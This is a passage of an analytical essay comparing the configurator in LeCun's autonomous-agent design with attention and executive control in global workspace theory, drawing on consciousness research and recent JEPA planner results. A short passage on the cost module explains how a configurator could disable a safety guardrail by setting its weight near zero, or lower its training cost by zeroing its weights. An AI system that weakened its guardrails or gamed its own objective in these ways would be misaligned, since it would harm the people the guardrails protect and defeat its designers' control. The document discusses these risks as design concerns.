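# The configurator in objective-driven AI, compared with attention and executive control in global workspace theory

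## Background: workspace, attention and executive control

The configurator is one module in a design for autonomous AI agents, and global workspace theory is a theory of how information in a mind becomes conscious. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that chooses its actions by predicting their results and minimising a cost, an approach LeCun calls objective-driven AI. Separate modules perceive the world, predict how it will change, score the predictions and propose actions. The configurator takes input from all of these modules and adjusts them for the current task.

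LeCun describes the configurator's role as executive control, the psychologists' term for setting goals and bringing other mental processes into line with them. He also writes that it adjusts the other modules' attention circuits. In global workspace theory, attention selects the information that becomes conscious. The configurator might do this too, it might do only executive control, or the answer might depend on how someone builds it. To tell which, we first need to distinguish the meanings of "attention" and "control", because these words cover several functions that a brain performs together but an engineer could build separately.

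### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory goes back to a 1988 book by the psychologist Bernard Baars. It starts from the idea that the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel. For example, people recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance quickly, without being aware of the steps.

This arrangement is efficient, but it leaves a coordination problem. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) illustrates the problem with thirsty elephants, which can walk straight to a water hole up to 50 kilometres away. To do this, an elephant has to combine evidence from its senses and memory, choose one destination, and keep to it for hours while adjusting the rest of its behaviour to suit. Separate processes could not do this without sharing their results.

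Baars's solution was the global workspace, a store of limited capacity whose contents are available to all the specialised processes. Dehaene and colleagues also give the example of a driver who notices that the fuel light is on. The driver's brain represents many things at once, including the road, the radio, the pressure of the seat and the fuel light. Each of these representations is a content, and they compete to enter the workspace because it can hold very few at a time, perhaps only one. A content can win because its stimulus is strong, or because attention has amplified it for its relevance to the current task. Once "the fuel light is on" has entered the workspace, all the other processes can use it, so the driver can mention it to a passenger, remember it an hour later, or start looking for petrol stations.

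According to the theory, being conscious of the fuel light means that information about it has entered the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that such entry is what people call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less".

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to have an experience. The workspace clearly concerns access. Reading it as a theory of felt experience as well requires a further claim. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) make that claim explicitly in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, reasoning that the two kinds of consciousness may coincide even though the concepts differ.

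Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later developed a neural version of the theory, which *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews. In this version, neurons with long-range connections carry the contents of the workspace. These neurons are spread across the cortex but concentrated in the prefrontal and parietal regions. When a content enters the workspace, the neurons that code for it suddenly become active together and inhibit the rest of the network, which is called ignition. In human recordings, brain activity on trials where people are aware of the stimulus diverges from activity on trials where they are not about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

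Van Vugt and colleagues (2018), whose study Butlin and colleagues summarise, trained monkeys to look towards one spot if they had seen a faint stimulus and towards another if they had not. Early activity in the visual cortex depended on whether the stimulus was present, while late activity in the prefrontal cortex matched the monkey's answer. This late activity appeared even on false alarms, when the monkey reported a stimulus that was not there.

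### Selection, gain and executive control

Suppose a robot faces a bench covered in screws, nuts and tools, and its job is to fit the red screw on the left.

Attention as selection means taking some contents and leaving others. In the robot, selection has happened once "the red screw on the left" is in the store that the other modules read from and "the blue screw on the right" is not. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* similarly treats attention as discarding some inputs and passing others on for further processing, though it allows for graded cases in which unselected inputs get through in weakened form. By that paper's estimate, selection accounts for only about half of the current meanings of "attention", which explains much of the confusion about the term. Selection can be bottom-up, driven by the strength of the input (a flash, a bang), or top-down, guided by the system's goals and present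 state.

In people, selection also happens in stages. Dehaene and colleagues describe attention as a hierarchy of unconscious sieves, separate from the final step that admits a content to the workspace. Mashour and colleagues likewise suggest that "attention" refers to a diverse set of filters, only the last of which controls entry. This last step is the selection that matters for workspace theory, because a content favoured by an earlier filter may never become conscious.

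Gain is how strongly a process responds. If the robot's response to red is turned up, every red thing on the bench produces a larger signal, but no single screw has been selected. Neuroscientists have measured the equivalent in single neurons in the visual cortex, which can respond more strongly to a stimulus when the animal attends to it. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, modelled this effect by assuming that attention works only through normalisation, the mechanism that adjusts a neuron's response when several stimuli are present. In their model, attention changes the gain when there is one stimulus. When several stimuli fall within the part of the visual field that the neuron responds to, attention has a larger effect, which simple multiplication does not describe.

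Gain is one example of a setting, which is a parameter, weight, gate or extra input that changes how a module processes whatever it receives. Modellers often leave out how a setting is chosen. Rothenstein and Tsotsos (2014), in *Attentional Modulation and Selection*, point out that models of attentional modulation generally take an "attention" parameter as given, along with the choice of neurons it applies to. Such models describe what happens to a neuron after something else has done the selecting. Rothenstein and Tsotsos's own model includes a selection mechanism, so it determines what to attend to while it adjusts the responses.

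Executive control sets and switches goals, and biases other processes to serve them. In the robot, it would decide when to stop fitting screws and clear the bench, and then prepare vision, memory and arm for clearing. Psychologists call the settings that prepare a mind for one task a task set, and they study task sets by having people switch tasks. *Neural correlates of task and source switching* describes the typical experiment, in which people learn two tasks that require them to classify different attributes of a stimulus, and then switch between the tasks from trial to trial. Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, find a general control ability and two narrower ones, for shifting between mental sets and for updating working memory (the small amount of information that a person keeps ready for use).

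In a healthy person these functions work together, so they are easy to conflate. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* even describes attention as the output of executive control, in which the executive selects the targets of attention and communicates them to the systems that put attention into effect. That may well be right about brains, but the executive that issues the instruction is still distinct from the mechanism that lets a content in. The main question about the configurator is whether an artificial executive that sets the targets thereby counts as selecting the contents.

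(Machine learning has its own use of "attention", for a calculation that weights the elements of an input by their relevance to one another. Its connection with attention in brains is loose.)

### The four workspace conditions

Judging whether a machine has a global workspace requires criteria more definite than the metaphor of a shared store. Butlin and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from neuroscience, philosophy and AI, divided the theory into four conditions of increasing strength. A later paper from a group again led by Butlin and Long, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), keeps all four conditions.

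GWT-1 requires several specialised systems that can operate in parallel. The group loosely calls these systems modules, and they may share hardware with one another and acquire their functions in training. The condition is deliberately weak because, on the most plausible reading of the theory, what matters is the process that joins the modules.

GWT-2 adds a workspace of limited capacity. The workspace must hold less than the modules that feed it can collectively supply. This creates a bottleneck, so the system needs attention to select which information gets through. Butlin and colleagues also mention engineering reasons for wanting a bottleneck. It is more efficient than connecting every module to every other, and it forces the system to learn compact representations that work across modalities such as vision and language.

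GWT-3 is global broadcast, which means that everything in the workspace is available to all modules. These include the perceptual modules that process the system's inputs, so information has to flow back to them from the workspace and affect how they process later inputs. GWT-1 and GWT-2 don't require this feedback, because a machine could meet both with information flowing only one way, from cameras and microphones through a limited-capacity workspace to a motor or a speaker.

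GWT-4 is state-dependent attention, and it has two parts that are worth pulling apart.

One part is state-dependent selection, which means that the mechanism that selects information for the workspace must respond to the state of the system as well as to new input. This requires top-down as well as bottom-up attention. A rough test would be to show the robot the same bench twice, once while it is looking for a screw and once while it is checking for hazards. If the same contents reach the workspace both times, selection does not depend on state, at least not in that respect. Butlin and colleagues allow the relevant state to include representations in other modules as well as in the workspace itself.

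The other part is successive querying, which means the system must be able to use the workspace to call on one module after another to carry out a complex task. Butlin and colleagues give the example of planning a dinner party. The planner looks in the fridge, recalls earlier dinners, imagines how a dish would taste and how hard it would be to cook, pictures the guests together, evaluates, and decides. Throughout, the workspace holds the goal, and perhaps summaries of interim conclusions, and passes queries and responses between modules.

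State-dependent attention does not seem to be enough for a system to query modules in succession, although Butlin and colleagues write of it "giving rise to" this capacity. Their own discussion suggests that a system with global broadcast can easily have state-dependent selection, because information already flows from the workspace to the modules, but that controlled and useful exchanges between modules require suitable training of the whole system. For example, a surveillance system might have a workspace that favours moving objects by night and faces by day, but never use what it has just found to decide what to look up next. Its selection would depend on its state, but it would have only half of GWT-4. It is less clear whether a system could have the other half alone. A program that always called vision, then memory, then a planner would query modules in succession in a thin sense, but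 nothing it learned on the way could redirect the next query, and it is doubtful that anyone defending the theory would accept it.

### Global availability and self-monitoring

Dehaene and colleagues argue that "consciousness" lumps together two kinds of computation, which they label C1 and C2. These terms often come up in discussions of machine consciousness, and LeCun uses them when he relates his design to research on the brain.

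C1 is global availability. The brain selects a piece of information and broadcasts it, making it available for flexible use and for report. The driver is conscious of the fuel light in this sense. C2 is self-monitoring, which psychologists call metacognition. A system tracks its own processing and obtains information about itself, such as whether it knows something or has just made a mistake. In people this produces a feeling of certainty or of error. Processing that involves neither C1 nor C2 is C0, or unconscious processing, and Dehaene and colleagues place most of what the brain does in this category.

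Dehaene, Lau and Kouider hold that C1, the global availability of information, and C2, self-monitoring, can each occur without the other. A person can report what they saw but badly misjudge how reliable their perception was, which is C1 without accurate C2. A self-monitoring process can also operate without the person being able to report it, which is C2 without C1. The four workspace conditions all concern C1. A module that gathers information about every other module in a machine might therefore contribute a good deal to C2 while playing no part in selecting what enters a workspace, and evidence of one kind of consciousness should not count as evidence of the other.

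### What meeting a condition would show

Butlin and colleagues call their conditions indicators and list fourteen, drawn from several rival theories and from work on agency and embodiment. They endorse none of the theories. They prefer this method to behavioural tests because developers can train an AI system to imitate human behaviour even if it works very differently inside. They also adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, the view that carrying out the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Many philosophers reject this view. How much weight an indicator deserves depends on how closely the machine's processes resemble those in the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how likely one thinks functionalism is to be true.

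The probability that a machine meeting all four conditions is conscious is *cs* + (1 − *c*)*b*, where *c* is someone's credence that workspace theory is true of machines as well as brains, *s* is the probability that the machine has a workspace of the right kind, and *b* is the probability that it is conscious if the theory is wrong. With illustrative values of 0.3 for *c*, 0.5 for *s* and 0.05 for *b*, the result is 0.185. If *c* is zero and *b* is unchanged, the result is 0.05 whatever the value of *s*.

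Some serious researchers set *c* low. Defenders of recurrent processing theory think that feedback loops within the brain's visual areas are enough for conscious vision, without a workspace. They argue that experiments seem to favour the workspace because they require people to report what they see, and reporting adds processes that come after the experience. Defenders of higher-order theories think that a mental state is conscious when the mind in some way represents itself as being in that state, and that unconscious contents can be in the workspace. They cite an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006), who flashed shapes along with a mask, a second image that made the shapes harder to see. In two of the masking conditions, people identified the shapes equally well but said they had seen them more often in one than in the other. Defenders of higher-order theories object that if the workspace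 explained awareness, more awareness should have come with better performance.

Experiments have done less to settle this than one would hope. Mudrik et al. (2025) cite a finding by Yaron and colleagues that one can predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it will support.

Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that, even if one accepts the theory, it is unclear how similar a machine's workspace must be to the human one. Open questions include whether the workspace has to serve a particular set of modules, whether entry has to resemble ignition, and whether a machine could qualify with several workspaces, none of them quite global. They also note that broadcast arguably has two stages, selection into the workspace and uptake by the modules that read from it, and that it is an open question which stage makes a content conscious.

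In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something much like a workspace inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is a small set of internal representations that the model is poised to report and uses in flexible reasoning. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this set while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French but continued writing in Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache regard the model as meeting the C1 criterion, though they want better evidence of ignition. They also expect some critics to argue that any theory that implies a chatbot is conscious must be false. Nobody had built a separate workspace into the model, and nothing in its training explicitly promoted one. A trained version of LeCun's agent might therefore have a workspace too, even though his diagram has no box labelled "workspace".

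## What the configurator is meant to do

LeCun's diagram has six boxes, one of which is the configurator. Of the other five, perception turns the agent's sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model fills in whatever perception missed and predicts how the world will change, including how it would change if the agent took a particular action. The cost module gives each actual or predicted state a single number for how bad it is. The short-term memory stores states with their costs, and the actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.

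The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun calls Mode-1 and Mode-2. In Mode-1, a policy (a network that maps states directly to actions) responds immediately to the current state, without using the world model or the cost module. In Mode-2, the agent plans by having the actor propose a sequence of actions. The world model predicts their results, the cost module scores the predictions, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the cost. Planning is slow and occupies the whole agent, so LeCun suggests training policies to imitate its results. For example, a robot that has fitted fifty screws by planning might then use a trained policy to fit the next one.

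LeCun omits the arrows into the configurator from his diagram to keep it readable, and he says little about what inputs they represent. He gives more detail about the outputs, which change the other modules' parameters and connection graphs (which parts of a network pass signals to which), so the configurator can route signals, switch on sub-networks and focus attention. He lists perception, the world model, the cost and the actor as the modules it configures. He doesn't list the short-term memory, although the diagram's caption could be read as including it.

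His account also starts from a task the agent already has. It leaves open whether a person supplies that task or the agent's own drives produce it.

### Why one configurable model

Building a separate world model for each task would remove much of the need for a configurator. LeCun gives two reasons to use a single model instead. First, one circuit can serve several tasks, which helps if parameter memory is limited and the agent can do the tasks one after another. Second, tasks can share knowledge. For example, a robot that has learned how screws roll while fitting them should be able to use that knowledge when it clears the bench, but with separate models it would have to learn it twice.

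LeCun imagines a generic world model of an environment, in which the configurator changes only a small portion of the parameters from task to task. He gives no figures, but suppose there are ten tasks and each needs its own version of 2% of the parameters. Ten separate models of *N* parameters would have 10*N* in total, while the shared model would have about 1.2*N*. He also suggests that sharing might allow reasoning by analogy, where the agent applies the model configured for one situation to another.

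Having a single configurable world model limits the agent to planning one complex task at a time, because the model can have only one configuration at once. LeCun thinks people may have the same limit for the same reason, and he tentatively connects it with consciousness. The limit doesn't apply to policies, since the agent can run several at once, each specialised for its own tasks.

All of this assumes that tasks overlap a good deal. If fitting screws and folding laundry require very different predictions, a small set of adjustable parameters may not be enough, and the engineer would again have to build separate models.

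### Adjusting perception, the world model and the actor

Most of what an agent could perceive is irrelevant to what it is doing. The configurator is meant to prime perception to extract the relevant part, much as people can prepare themselves to find an item in a cluttered drawer or fruit in a forest. LeCun suggests that when the agent has to detect simple patterns quickly, the configurator could change the weights in the low layers of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Strengthening the response of the filters for red, for example, would be a change of gain. When the task involves relations between objects, such as assembling two parts with screws, he suggests the configurator could instead change tokens in the high layers, which might be transformer blocks.

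A transformer block takes in a set of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one by mixing in information from the others. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ),

where *s*ᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant *j* is to *i*. An extra token from the configurator simply joins the sum. Suppose that token *i* had been drawing on two others, one for the red screw and one for the blue, with equal scores and so a weight of 1/2 each. If the configurator's token has the same score, all three get 1/3. The ratio between red and blue hasn't changed, because within a single block the newcomer takes weight from both in proportion. But token *i* now carries some of the configurator's information, so it can score the screws differently in the next block, and there red can gain at the expense of blue.

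The configurator can therefore change how information flows through the network without changing any of the network's weights. LeCun considers this a convenient way to specify a wide range of functions. (Whether it amounts to selecting contents is a separate matter.)

How the configurator adjusts the world model depends on how far ahead the agent is predicting. To predict the next moment of a video, a network mostly has to move local features a short way across the image, so the configurator might use gates to change where those features go. Longer-term predictions are about objects and their interactions, and for these LeCun again prefers transformers with extra tokens. A transformer of this kind treats its inputs the same way whatever their order, so any object can go in any input slot.

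The configurator might also affect which futures the agent considers. Because the world is not fully predictable, the world model can generate several predictions from the same starting point by varying a latent variable that represents what the agent does not know. LeCun mentions that the configurator could set the variable's distribution, and that using earlier predictions to do so would favour "good" trajectories. A robot configured this way might rarely imagine the screw slipping, which would speed up planning but could also make the robot overconfident.

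In Mode-1, the configurator adjusts the policy. This mode goes from perception to action without using the world model or the cost, so changing their settings would not affect the action. In Mode-2, the actor is mainly an optimiser, and the configurator can steer it by changing the cost.

### Adjusting the cost

LeCun writes that the configurator's most important function may be to set subgoals and configure the cost module for them. The simplest version uses a weighted sum:

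*C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ *IC*ᵢ(*s*) + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *TC*ⱼ(*s*).

Here *s* is a state of the world. Each *IC*ᵢ is one part of the intrinsic cost, such as the cost of strain on a joint or a low battery. The designer fixes these parts, and training cannot change them. Each *TC*ⱼ is one part of the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost and can also represent a subgoal, such as getting the red screw into its hole. The configurator sets the weights *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ.

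The cost of a plan is the sum of *C* over the states the world model predicts for it. If the weights stay the same throughout the plan, one can sum the intrinsic and task costs separately and apply the weights at the end. Suppose the robot has two plans for the red screw. Plan P turns the screw gently and leaves it loose, with an intrinsic cost of 1 and a task cost of 4. Plan Q tightens the screw fully but strains the wrist, with an intrinsic cost of 3 and a task cost of 1.

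| Weights (*u*, *v*) | Cost of plan P | Cost of plan Q | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | P |
| (1, 2) | 1 + 8 = 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Q |

The configurator has changed the choice without changing either plan, and the world model's predictions are the same in both rows. The choice depends only on the ratio of the weights. P has the lower cost when *v*/*u* is below 2/3, and Q does when it is above, so raising *v* from 0.6 to 0.7 reverses the choice, but raising it from 0.7 to 70 doesn't change it again.

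A real planner would develop its own plan instead of choosing between two given ones. LeCun assumes that all the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in its actions would raise or lower the cost, and use this to improve the plan step by step. The weights therefore also influence which plans it arrives at. With *v* set to 2, an actor that started from P would probably move towards something like Q, and it might find a better plan than either, such as repositioning the arm before turning the screw.

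LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting. He means that its parts *IC*ᵢ are fixed, though the configurator can change their weights. He warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. He therefore suggests simple weights for the intrinsic cost and allows more elaborate modulation of the critic. For example, a transformer could measure how far the world is from a desired relation, such as the nut being on the screw, and extra tokens could change which relation it measures.

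I'm not sure simple weights are enough to remove the danger, and the formula gives reason for doubt.

If one part of the intrinsic cost penalises hitting people, setting its weight *u*ᵢ close to zero would disable that guardrail about as effectively as deleting it. The formula sets no minimum for *u*ᵢ, though a careful designer would presumably fix some of the weights or give them minimum values.

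### Where the configurator acts in a planning episode

The configurator does its work before a Mode-2 episode begins, and LeCun's seven steps for the episode don't include it. If the task is to fit the red screw on the left, the configurator might prime perception for screws and holes, prepare the world model for objects in contact, and give a high weight to the cost of an unfitted screw.

1. Perception extracts a representation of the current state, *s*[0], and the cost module computes and stores its cost. The configurator's priming affects which details *s*[0] includes.
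2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, *a*[0] to *a*[*T*]. A policy that the configurator has already adjusted for the task can supply the first guess.
3. The world model, as configured, predicts the resulting states one after another, using *s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
4. The cost module adds up *C*(*s*[*t*]) over the predicted states, using the configurator's weights.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
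6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors.
7. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs, which the critic can later learn from. The agent then looks at the world again and starts a new episode.

In this description, the configurator need not act while steps 2 to 5 repeat, but it must act again when the agent moves to a new subgoal. Once the screw is in, for example, the robot needs a cost that favours fitting the nut. LeCun does not specify what would signal to the configurator that a subgoal is complete, and he leaves open how it would find a sequence of subgoals.

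In his design, subgoals can also come from hierarchical planning, in which a high-level world model makes coarse predictions far ahead and a low-level one makes detailed predictions over short periods. The high-level planner searches for abstract actions that would achieve the overall objective, and each abstract action becomes a condition for the low-level planner to satisfy. Someone commuting to work might plan to drive to the station and catch a train, and only then work out how to get to the car. The configurator does not have to supply these subgoals, though it may adjust the cost modules that check whether the conditions are met.

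### How to build and train it

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview published four months before the full paper, lists how to build and train the configurator among the unsolved problems. The full paper describes in much more detail what the configurator would change, but gives no method for training it. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of the poorly understood parts of his proposal. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier critic's complaint that the configurator is underspecified.

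If the configurator were trained like the other modules, by gradient descent on the cost, it could lower *C*(*s*) just by shrinking the weights it controls. With every weight at zero, every plan would have zero cost, and the robot would have no reason to pick up a screwdriver. The configurator would need to be trained on a measure it cannot adjust, such as the unweighted intrinsic cost over a long period. This would fit LeCun's view that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise intrinsic cost over the long run. But a long time can pass between a choice of settings and its consequences, which makes it hard to learn which settings were good.

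### System M

In March 2026, LeCun returned to the control of a whole agent to address a different problem. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) observe that AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment. Before deployment, engineers choose the data and decide which kind of training comes next. Children make these choices themselves, as when a toddler with a new toy watches someone else play with it, tries it out, or stops to imagine what it could do.

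The proposed architecture has a System A, which learns from observation, and a System B, which learns from action. A meta-controller called System M switches between them and connects them to an episodic memory. Dupoux and colleagues compare System M to the control plane of a computer network, which directs traffic without processing it. System M likewise does not handle raw sensory input or motor commands.

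The configurator monitors a small set of signals about the agent's state. Some concern the agent's processing, such as prediction error, uncertainty, novelty and how fast it is learning. Others come from the body, such as energy level or pain. Built-in detectors also respond to a few important features of the environment, such as a direct gaze or an object looming towards the agent.

System M's outputs open and close the pathways between components. They can also switch a component's learning on or off while it runs, give it targets or internal rewards, and replay old experiences from memory. Dupoux and colleagues write this as a policy π(*a*ᵐ | *s*ᵐ), which maps the monitored signals *s*ᵐ to a control action *a*ᵐ. One of their biological examples is sleep, when the brain shuts off most sensory input and motor output but keeps replaying memories and learning from them. A robot with a System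 M might experiment with an unfamiliar fastener when its prediction error is high, then disconnect its motors and train on what it recorded.

System M and the 2022 configurator respond to different kinds of change. If the robot switches from fitting screws to clearing the bench, the configurator has to change its settings, but System M may have nothing to do, since the robot could go on acting and learning in the same way. System M has to reroute the data when the robot stops trying a task and starts watching a person do it, even though the goal stays the same.

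LeCun's configurator and System M also differ in their inputs. The configurator takes unspecified input from every module, which could include a detailed representation of the scene. A controller that receives only a signal of high prediction error cannot distinguish a red screw from a blue one. Their outputs partly overlap, since both can route signals and change the agent's goals. Dupoux and colleagues mention the 2022 configurator separately, as a way of specifying tasks flexibly, so System M looks more like a companion to it than a replacement.

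They also propose an origin for System M, something the configurator lacks. Its core policy would be a hardwired table of when to explore, plan and act, found by an outer process modelled on evolution. A set of parameters φ, acting as a genome, would specify the initial Systems A and B and the fixed System M. Each agent would live and learn in a simulated environment, and the outer process would adjust φ according to how well the agent did over its lifetime. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because each lifetime provides only one data point and the method may need millions. Dupoux and colleagues present System M as a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning of this breadth is probably decades away.

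### What researchers had built by late 2026

As of late 2026, no planner based on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's preferred kind of world model, seems to contain a learned configurator. A JEPA predicts abstract representations of future states instead of their pixels. Researchers have built several JEPA-based planners, but people still supply the goal, usually as an image of the desired result, and most of the settings.

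The planners have made the most progress with subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes a robot arm that works from a single goal image. A high-level planner predicts a path to the goal, and the first predicted state on it becomes the subgoal for a low-level planner. This helps when the robot must first move away from the goal, because a planner that only reduces its distance to the goal image gets stuck. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of trials, against 0% for a single-level planner with the same low-level architecture and training data.

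*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from LeCun's company Advanced Machine Intelligence and several universities, gives each level its own learned representation. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, but with four levels it fell to 63%. On a task with a T-shaped block to push, even three levels did badly, probably because the training episodes were too short. The best number of levels therefore depends on the environment, and the researchers chose it themselves, along with the time each level covers. They leave goals expressed in words to future work.

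The higher levels of H-JEPA also learned to drop detail without a configurator. In one environment, an agent shared four rooms with a distractor that moved around and occasionally teleported. The higher levels kept the agent's position but lost much of the distractor's, because they could not predict it far ahead. LeCun wants the configurator to leave out what is irrelevant to the task, and in this case the unpredictable information was also irrelevant. If the task had been to catch the distractor, the same representation would have lacked much of the information the agent needed.

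In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a goal image. They trained a network on successful demonstrations of the block-pushing task to predict the next subgoal from the current state, then used a world model to find actions to reach it. From random starting positions, the system succeeded 82% of the time, while a single-level planner with a goal image never did. The network learns to supply subgoals, but it has no input for specifying a task. The goal is implicit in the demonstrations, so changing it would presumably require retraining the network.

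Changing the cost can help by itself, as LeCun's design assumes. In the maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the lowest-level world model fixed and varied only the representation in which they measured distance to the goal. In every model with more than one level, at least one higher-level representation gave better results than the lowest. The same change brought no clear benefit on two manipulation tasks. The researchers made this change by hand and tested where it helped, and a configurator would have to learn to do both. Some of the cost's weights also depend on the environment. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a planning cost for H-JEPA with one weight fixed at 0.2 for the lowest level in two environments and at zero everywhere else.

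*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) comes closer to a trainable, task-specific cost. It keeps the visual encoder and world model fixed and trains a small adapter that changes how the planner measures distance to the goal. Training starts with trajectories that begin near the goal, then expands to ones that begin farther away. The adapter improved planning in two environments, which gives some support to LeCun's idea that tasks can share a world model and differ in a small number of parameters. But the adapter has to be fitted separately for each task, and no module chooses between adapters as the agent works.

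*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly follows LeCun's proposal for perception. Its system, ConfigWM, uses a description of the task in words to change how it represents an image. Transformer layers process the description together with the visual features, much as LeCun suggested. In training, the network receives a cluttered image and a description of the target, and learns to predict the representation of the same scene without the distractors. The world model then learns how these task-specific representations change when the agent acts.

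Shen and colleagues tested ConfigWM in three simulated environments, adding up to eight moving distractors that resembled the target. In the block-pushing environment, for example, the distractors were T-shaped blocks in other colours, and the description specified which block was the target. Averaged over the three environments, ConfigWM kept 84% of its distractor-free success rate when there were eight distractors, while the other systems kept 42% of theirs. Training the other systems on cluttered scenes did not reliably close the gap.

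One comparison system differed from ConfigWM only in how it turned images into states. Unlike that system's encoder, ConfigWM's receives the task description and was also trained on matched pairs of cluttered and clean images, so some of ConfigWM's advantage may come from the pairs.

ConfigWM covers only one of the configurator's jobs. A person writes the description and supplies the goal image, and the system keeps the same description throughout planning. The cost is always the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. No module uses the agent's state to decide what the description should be, so the robot could find the red screw on request but would need someone to tell it when to start looking for the nut.

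## The case that the configurator is the workspace's top-down attention

Unlike ConfigWM, the full configurator might not need a person to describe the task, because it takes input from every other module and could use that input to determine what perception should look for next. In workspace theory, top-down attention has a similar role, selecting contents for the workspace according to the system's goals and present state. This similarity is one reason to identify the configurator with top-down attention.

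Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the configurator and the workspace's top-down attention. A defender of the view has to combine LeCun's description of his design with conditions that workspace theorists wrote for other systems. None of these researchers has endorsed the combination.

### The argument

1. According to LeCun, the configurator takes input from all the other modules, so its settings can depend on the state of the whole agent.
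2. LeCun also writes that the configurator primes perception to extract what is relevant to the task, and prepares the world model to represent and predict the relevant aspects of the world.
3. What the agent represents therefore depends on its own state and goal as well as on its sensors. This follows from LeCun's two claims, though he does not draw the conclusion himself.
4. The agent's representation of the world serves as its workspace, because the other modules all draw on it. The defender has to add this premise, since LeCun never calls anything in his design a workspace.
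5. Selection for a workspace counts as top-down attention if it responds to the system's state as well as to new input. This is the first part of GWT-4, the state-dependence condition of Butlin and colleagues.
6. The configurator is therefore the workspace's top-down attention. This conclusion is the defender's own.

Suppose a robot's bench holds a red screw, a blue screw and a frayed cable. While the robot is fitting screws, the configurator primes perception for screws and holes, and the robot's estimate of the state of the world includes the red screw's position but not the cable. Then the cost module registers a small electric shock. The configurator receives this signal and primes perception for hazards, and the next estimate includes the cable. The camera image of the bench is the same both times, so the difference between the estimates must come from a change in the robot's own state.

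For this to work, the configurator has to use its inputs. If it looked up the settings for "fit screws" in a table, perception would still depend on the goal, but the shock would make no difference until someone changed the task. LeCun's text is consistent with either version.

The premise that the agent has a workspace needs more defence. The best candidate is the estimated state of the world, together with the world model and short-term memory that maintain it. In LeCun's design the cost module scores this state, the actor chooses actions from it, the world model predicts from it and the memory stores it. The world model also uses the memory to fill in missing information and correct inconsistencies. This resembles the account of conscious perception in Dehaene's (2026) Collège de France lecture *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, which describes conscious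 representations as integrating incoming signals into an internal model of the world.

The estimated state would also be selective. LeCun cites evidence that people plan with simplified representations that leave out irrelevant details, and he wants perception to extract only the small part of a scene that matters. But he sets no limit on how much the state can hold and does not describe contents competing to get into it. So the defender has to count the fact that perception extracts the screw and ignores the cable as the selection that workspace theory requires.

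*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) interprets attentional control as a policy for admitting behaviourally relevant information to the workspace and excluding the rest. The paper is not about LeCun's design, but a trained configurator would be much the same kind of policy, since it would map the agent's state to settings that determine what perception extracts.

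### A workspace that configures its processors

The best evidence for this view comes from one of the founding papers of the neural version of workspace theory, *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998). In it, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux set out to explain why some tasks take conscious effort and others don't. Computational difficulty can't be the reason, because people see and move without noticing the enormous amount of processing this takes, yet they have to concentrate to work out 37 − 9.

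They argue that specialised processors can handle routine tasks by themselves, while effortful tasks also need the workspace. Five kinds of processor connect to it, for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. The first four roughly correspond to LeCun's perception module, actor, short-term memory and cost module. The world model has no obvious counterpart among the five, which helps a defender argue that it is part of the workspace.

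LeCun suggests that the configurator's counterpart in the brain may be the prefrontal circuits that handle executive control and adjust attention. According to the 1998 theory, part of the prefrontal cortex should also contribute heavily to the workspace. This overlap is weak evidence that the configurator is the workspace's top-down attention, because LeCun also places the world model and the critic in the prefrontal cortex.

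The 1998 paper's account of how information gets into the workspace is much more useful to the defender. At any moment, only some of the processors' signals reach it. Dehaene and colleagues propose that the workspace controls this itself, through descending connections that amplify the signals of some processors and suppress those of others. In their simulation, the activity of an excitatory unit is

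*S* = σ(*A* × *F*(*D*)).

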